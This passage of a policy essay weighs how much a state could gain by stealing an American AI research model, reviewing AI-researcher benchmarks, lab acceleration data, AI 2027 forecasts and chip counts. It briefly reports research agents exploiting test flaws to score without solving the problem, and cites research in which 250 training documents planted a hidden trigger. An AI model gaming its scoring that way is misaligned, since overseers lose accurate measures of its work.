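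### Choosing what to work on

*TasteVal* gives the researcher a problem to solve. An automated researcher would also have to choose which problems to use its chips on, and test results for that ability are less favourable to AI.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas. They matched the human communities in choosing broad directions but fell far behind in choosing concrete approaches. However, the test would mark down a good idea that no human had thought of.

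Experts do not always agree on which proposals are good, either. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which experienced researchers had picked the better one in each pair. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those choices 77 per cent of the time. A project's leaders could find it hard to tell whether their copies were choosing well until they had already used the chips to do the research.

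Even on set problems, the models have not shown much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final solutions by comparing them with the published literature. None contained an important component that was entirely new. Neither did the experts' solutions, so the result may reflect the use of 40-hour tasks more than the models' abilities. Most of the better solutions, by people and models alike, combined known methods.

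### Whether AI has sped up the labs

The labs' own records cover much larger experiments than the benchmarks do, but they show people still choosing most of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

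By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which are higher than its own costs, and the heaviest tenth used over $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, a little under half the pay of a junior researcher.

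OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. In August, the number of experiments per person running them was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a lot over the same period. With about three times the compute budget of 2025, researchers could run three times as many experiments without choosing them any better. The count also doesn't measure the experiments' size or results. OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of research to rise as fast as these measures, and it thinks compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

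People still do much of the work that requires judgement. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's figures are therefore weak evidence of how a million copies would perform with few experienced people to direct them.

Google DeepMind found a smaller effect. It reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

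A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His statement and the October report are compatible if new improvements are getting harder to find and AI assistance is keeping progress steady. Something may also have changed in that month. The October report is better evidence of how much research had sped up by October, because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was judging his own lab's work.

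METR found a larger effect at Anthropic in an 11-week study, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models.

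METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Of the three labs' records, Anthropic's therefore best supports the view that AI researchers add something beyond what extra chips provide. But it does not show what they could do with a small, fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's total compute was also growing fast.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Stolen weights would not include that information.

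### Nine agents on a research problem

Anthropic gave agents much more freedom in an experiment published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. This matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

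The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Wen and colleagues measured the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then scored each method by the fraction of that gap it closed. If the weak model reached 60 per cent and the strong model 80, for example, a method that reached 75 would score 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. The effort cost about $18,000, which Anthropic says covers the tokens and the model training.

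This shows that AI agents can do useful research quickly and at low cost on a problem with a clear score, but not that they use experiment compute more efficiently than people. Wen and colleagues did not limit the agents and people to the same number of experiments, and the agents worked far more hours. The agents could also submit unlimited solutions for scoring, which helped them exploit flaws in the test. On a set of mathematics problems, for instance, they found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the research problem.

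The agents also duplicated each other's work. When all nine started with the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few kinds of method. Giving each a different direction at the start kept their ideas varied, and they made faster progress and reached a higher score. A state project might run hundreds of thousands of copies, and inventing enough different directions for that many would be much harder than for nine.

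Wen and colleagues then tested whether two methods the agents had found using data about chat preferences also worked on mathematics and programming. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's unaided guesses were much worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one successful method on Claude Sonnet 4.0, using Anthropic's full-scale training system. The method had closed 78 per cent of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet's result by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and that other ways of questioning it might have worked. This was one attempt with one method, but this kind of failure would do the most harm to a project with few chips.

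### From small experiments to large models

Tests of AI researchers use very little compute by the standards of leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5 took between 86 million and 400 million H100-hours. A near-frontier experiment using 1 per cent as much would take 0.9 million to 4 million H100-hours, about 20,000 to 100,000 times the 40 H100-hours in *TasteVal*. Nobody has published a comparison of AI and human researchers at that scale.

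Small tasks also give quick and reliable feedback. In the benchmark, scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score is a good guide to the final result. Real researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this on four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data for checking solutions. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so they might have done worse under these conditions too.

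Reading small trials correctly matters more when the confirming runs are large. Suppose a project tests 100 ideas, ten of which would help a big model, and eight of the good ideas and 18 of the bad ones pass the small trials. If the small trials take 400 chip-days per idea and each confirming run takes 10,000, the project uses 300,000 chip-days to find eight improvements, or 37,500 for each. If it read the small trials more carefully, keeping the same eight good ideas but only five bad ones, each improvement would take 21,250 chip-days.

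Today's models are weak at telling real improvements from chance. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Mistaking chance for improvement wastes an hour or two on a one-chip task, but a project that sent chance results on to confirming runs could waste a large part of its compute.

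OpenAI's records include an accidental test of whether labs can move their experiments to other models. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week researchers used 59 per cent fewer chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. OpenAI concludes that compute is flexible and shifts to other uses. The figures do not show whether researchers learned as much from the replacement experiments.

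If results from small experiments often fail to carry over to larger ones, as happened on Sonnet, a project short of chips would either use its few large runs on changes that turn out not to work or build a successor from changes it had never tested at full size. The original lab would face the same failures but would have more chips for further tests.

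## Scenarios in which China steals a research model

Some forecasters have written scenarios in which China obtains American models, with figures for each side's compute and pace of research. A scenario is weak evidence of what will happen, but readers can change its figures to see which ones most affect the outcome.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In early 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how well a lab turns compute into capability. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers, but it chooses experiments only as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. China steals Agent-2's weights in February.

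DeepCent then uses Agent-2 for its own research but falls behind again, and by August it trails OpenBrain by two months. AI has by then made algorithmic progress 25 times as fast at OpenBrain as it would be with human researchers alone, and ten times as fast at DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute DeepCent's slower pace mainly to having about half as much compute as OpenBrain. DeepCent's model is also older, because OpenBrain has already trained Agent-3.

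DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. At 25 times the human pace, OpenBrain makes just over four years of ordinary progress in that time, which DeepCent would need five months to repeat. DeepCent keeps learning about OpenBrain's methods until the summer, and without that the lag would be longer.

The compute figures come from *Why America Wins*, a companion essay to the scenario, also published by the AI Futures Project. *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent, and it expects little change through 2027. In the scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips in a national project, which gives the project 10 per cent of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The United States therefore has a five to one advantage over China as a whole, but its leading company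 has only 1.5 to two times the compute of the Chinese project, and China trails by three to six months through 2028.

### Few copies and many experiments

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimates how the leading American lab in the scenario would divide its chips.

| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Producing artificial training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
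| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running copies for research | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls these shares a best guess. He caps copies at 6 per cent because the lab would already have plenty of research labour, and more copies would take chips from experiments. The 2024 share for experiments is probably too low, because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year.

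With 6 per cent of its chips, the lab runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. Over the year, its stock of chips for running copies grows from 400,000 to 1 million H100e, and better methods shrink the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. Dean also assumes that the lab has special inference chips with twice the memory bandwidth of H100s for the same arithmetic speed. A thousand of these could run 440,000 copies of the larger model at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350.

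Dean's early-2027 figures work out to about 430 tokens per second for each B300e, compared with about 250 in SemiAnalysis's tests of real B300s. A Chinese project would not have the special chips, so it would run fewer copies on the same computing power.

If the middle Chinese project followed Dean's split, it would use 14,400 of its 240,000 B300e to run copies. At Dean's rates, it could run about 27,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. On today's B300s, which lose much of their total output at such speeds, it could run nearer 5,000. Even 5,000 fast copies would make a large research staff. The project would have 84,000 B300e for their experiments, while an American lab with 1.8 million B300e would have 630,000. On this account, a state short of chips could staff its project fairly easily but would run short of compute for testing ideas.

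### Why a thousand times more talent adds so little

The AI Futures Project considers whether China could make up for its lack of chips with people. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, but American labs recruit from all over the world. Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency that these labs attract many Chinese researchers, partly because they offer more compute. Even if China had two to four times as much talent, the AI Futures Project thinks it would matter little, because in its model 1,000 times as much top-level talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. The same diminishing returns would limit what a thief could gain by running many copies of a stolen model.

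Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain where the 25 comes from. They imagine a lab with 30 copies for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as a person and as well as the lab's best researcher. That is 900 times as much labour, before counting its higher quality. One of their calculations has four steps:

- Making every researcher 30 times as fast leaves each with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, so progress speeds up only 7-fold.
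- Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3, since they can plan experiments more carefully and stop poor ones early.
- Bringing everyone up to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5.
- Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which costs the lab roughly half of the gain.

The result is 26, with a 90 per cent interval of 8 to 139. The first step relies on a poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that they would work at 60 per cent of their present pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent because they thought researchers at leading labs depended more on compute. Keeping the 60 per cent would raise the result to about 50.

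Another calculation, which starts from five lab employees' guesses about a similar situation, gives 24. The agreement counts for less because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends. A third approach, which multiplies estimates of many separate gains, gave 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

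A 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in thinking corresponds to an r of about −0.04 in the constant-elasticity formula, or a little lower if the copies' quality counts as extra thinking. This implies a much milder bottleneck than Erdil and Barnett's r of −0.4, which would allow only a fivefold gain.

Critics have also questioned these multipliers. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that, without AI help or more compute, the forecast's own estimates add up to well over a century of work before AI far surpasses people at everything. The multipliers compress that into about a year. If they are much too high, China would have more time to add chips, and each month of lag would set it back less.

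Evidence from real labs covers only the start of this acceleration. In the scenario, AI roughly doubles OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress around the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was also about twofold, but for overall improvement on well-defined tasks. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. A doubling would be consistent with either a mild or a severe bottleneck.

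### The scenario with late-2026 chip counts

Kokotajlo and colleagues expected China to have 3 million H100e by mid-2026. ChinaTalk counted 1.8 million in the country in spring 2026. Much of the difference comes from Huawei, which they expected to make 2 million Ascend 910Cs in a year. Later estimates put total sales of that chip by spring 2026 at 650,000 to 907,000. Their scenario also includes 450,000 H100e of newly smuggled chips, almost as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling to date.

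The national ratio has therefore moved against China, from five to one in the scenario to between seven and eleven to one in most recent estimates. The ratio between the leading projects has too. If China pooled two thirds of the roughly 1 million B300e on its territory, as it does in *AI 2027*, OpenAI and Anthropic would each still have 2.7 times as much, with a projected 1.8 million apiece. To restore the scenario's ratio of two to one, China would have to pool 900,000, nearly all of its compute.

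The table shows how long different Chinese projects would need to repeat two months of the leading American lab's progress, assuming equally good models and a fixed number of chips on each side. A λ below 1 accounts for duplicated work.

| Chinese project | Compute compared with the American leader | Time needed at λ = 1 | Time needed at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent in *AI 2027* | 50% | 4 months | 3 months |
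| Two thirds of the chips in China | 37% | 5 months | 4 months |
| Middle project | 13% | 15 months | 8 months |
| Small project | 3% | 6 years | 2 years |

Parrack is more optimistic about the side with fewer chips, estimating that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast. That implies a λ of about 0.5, at which the middle project would need five to six months.

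Parrack also distinguishes America's research lead of a few months from its compute lead of several years. Stolen weights could erase much of the research lead at once, but the United States would still have its compute and could use it to rebuild that lead. With the newer chip counts, it would do so faster than in *AI 2027*, unless China pooled almost all its chips or kept obtaining American work.

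### If only China pools its chips

The AI Futures Project assumes that China centralises almost all its compute by 2027, while the United States hardly centralises at all. It calls this assumption conservative, meaning generous to China. The table tests the assumption with the late-2026 figures. The American side is either one leading lab or OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and the Chinese side is either ByteDance's AI lab or a project with two thirds of the chips in China.

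| | One American lab | OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's AI lab | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Two thirds of the chips in China | 2.7 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

If only China pools its compute, the American advantage halves, but merging just two American labs restores it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the White House draws up a similar plan to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, against DeepCent's 10 per cent. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect serious political and legal trouble if the companies resist. A Chinese project might therefore stay ahead in pooling compute for some time, even though the theft would give Washington a strong reason to act.

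China would face obstacles too. In the scenario, it sends 80 per cent of new chips to a single site instead of seizing most existing ones. Because China's stock of chips doubles in about a year, the site soon has 40 per cent of the country's AI compute. In reality, 80 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026 would be 170,000 to 240,000 B300e. A year of this policy would therefore produce something like the middle project, unless China also diverted a large supply of imported chips.

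The scenario also makes generous assumptions about how well pooled chips would work together. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepCent's mix of weaker chips makes its training software slow and prone to failure, but they have the stolen Agent-2 fix most of this within about a month. An AI system could plausibly rewrite the software that quickly, but it could not speed up the physical connections between scattered data centres.

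China has not followed the scenario's timetable so far. In the scenario, DeepCent begins absorbing the country's other AI developers in mid-2026, but Pilz and Khan still treat ByteDance and DeepSeek as separate developers in their estimates for the end of that year.

### What China would want from a stolen model

A government would be more likely to pool its chips if it thought automated AI research would decide its future. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that China seems to have a different goal from American companies. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, he argues that American companies want the most capable systems above all else, including systems that can improve themselves, while China seeks wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many purposes. In his view, these models have tended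 to trail the leading American ones by about half a year.

Lohn thinks China's reasons to steal models were limited until recently and are now growing. The best models give an advantage in finding software weaknesses. Anthropic did not make its Mythos model generally available, so China could not simply try it to learn what it could do. Stolen technology could also strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies' sales and influence abroad.

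None of these uses needs much compute for experiments. A copy that searches programs for flaws doesn't need to train any models, so even the small project could use thousands of copies. China might therefore find a theft worthwhile even if it doesn't expect to win a race in AI research, and it might use its chips for other work afterwards.

Lohn also gives reasons China might be cautious about using a stolen model. Beijing blocks American AI services, worries about depending on foreign technology, and knows that a developer can build hidden behaviour into a model. He cites research in which 250 documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger. A state that feared sabotage would have to check a stolen AI researcher's results before building on them, and rerunning the experiments would use scarce compute.

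Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of the American AI chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn takes this as a sign that Beijing prefers to support its own chipmakers, even if that means shortages. A government that expected a few months' lead in AI research to be decisive would probably have bought the chips. Beijing might change its mind if it obtained a working automated researcher, but by then it would have lost months of deliveries.

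### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) treats compute as the most important ingredient of advanced AI. In its first scenario, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the second, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

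Anthropic argues, much as *AI 2027* does, that the side with more compute also finds better algorithms, and that its advantage compounds as AI systems do more of the research. The two arrive at different lags because their assumptions about pooling and access to American work differ.

| Scenario | Compute | Chinese access to American work | China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 5 to 1 nationally, up to 2 to 1 between leading projects | One stolen model, and research methods until mid-2027 | 3–6 months |
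| Anthropic, tighter controls | About 11 to 1 nationally, from a study it cites | Mostly cut off | 12–24 months |
| Anthropic, loopholes remain | A smaller American advantage | Distillation and use of American models for research | A few months |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese developers that offer cheaper models and has accused several of them of copying its own. It also campaigns for the policies the paper recommends, which include stricter chip controls, action against distillation and government support for American AI exports. Other researchers' chip counts support its claim of a large and probably growing compute gap. Its figure of 12 to 24 months has less support, since Anthropic presents it as something policy might achieve and not as the result of a calculation. The November rule on chips rented abroad has since partly met one of Anthropic's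 requests.

The paper covers distillation and access to chips but not stolen weights. A theft would change the first scenario more than the second, because it would immediately close a gap of one or two years, compared with a few months if the loopholes had stayed open. Tighter controls would therefore make American weights more valuable to steal, but would leave the thief with fewer chips to run them on.

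### If the decisive period comes later

The AI Futures Project accepts one serious objection to its conclusion, which is that China will be in a strong position if AI research does not accelerate sharply until the 2030s. China already has an advantage in electricity supply, and the group thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment might delay that until the late 2030s.

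The group's expectations have moved towards this later period. In *AI 2027*, AI far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, that would happen in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act to delay it.

How much China would gain by then is uncertain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute will rise from about 11 per cent to about 15 per cent by 2031. An earlier version gives the AI Futures Project's newer assumptions, in which the US share falls from 87 per cent in 2026 to 84 per cent by the end of the decade and China's rises from 11 to nearly 16. The US share would fall from eight times China's to about five times, the ratio at the start of *AI 2027*.

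However, Europe 2031 measures these shares by electrical power, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are less efficient. It puts China's present share at only about 5 per cent in H100e. If Chinese chips stayed that inefficient, 15 per cent of the world's AI power capacity would be about 7 per cent of its computing power. Somala and Bye's forecast that Huawei will still be four years behind Nvidia in 2030 also suggests a slow recovery. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* imagines a stronger response, in which China starts 15 years behind in the machines that print chips and pushes much harder to build its own once it sees it is losing.

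A different objection comes from Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, which argues that two countries only months apart are practically level, and that how fast each is improving matters as much as who is ahead. This is reasonable if AI keeps developing over decades, but it fits *AI 2027* poorly, because in that scenario two months bring four years' worth of ordinary progress.

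Slower progress would also keep a stolen model useful for longer. If the original lab needed two years rather than a few months to build something clearly better, the thief would have time to adapt the model to Huawei's chips and add more of those chips before the model became obsolete.
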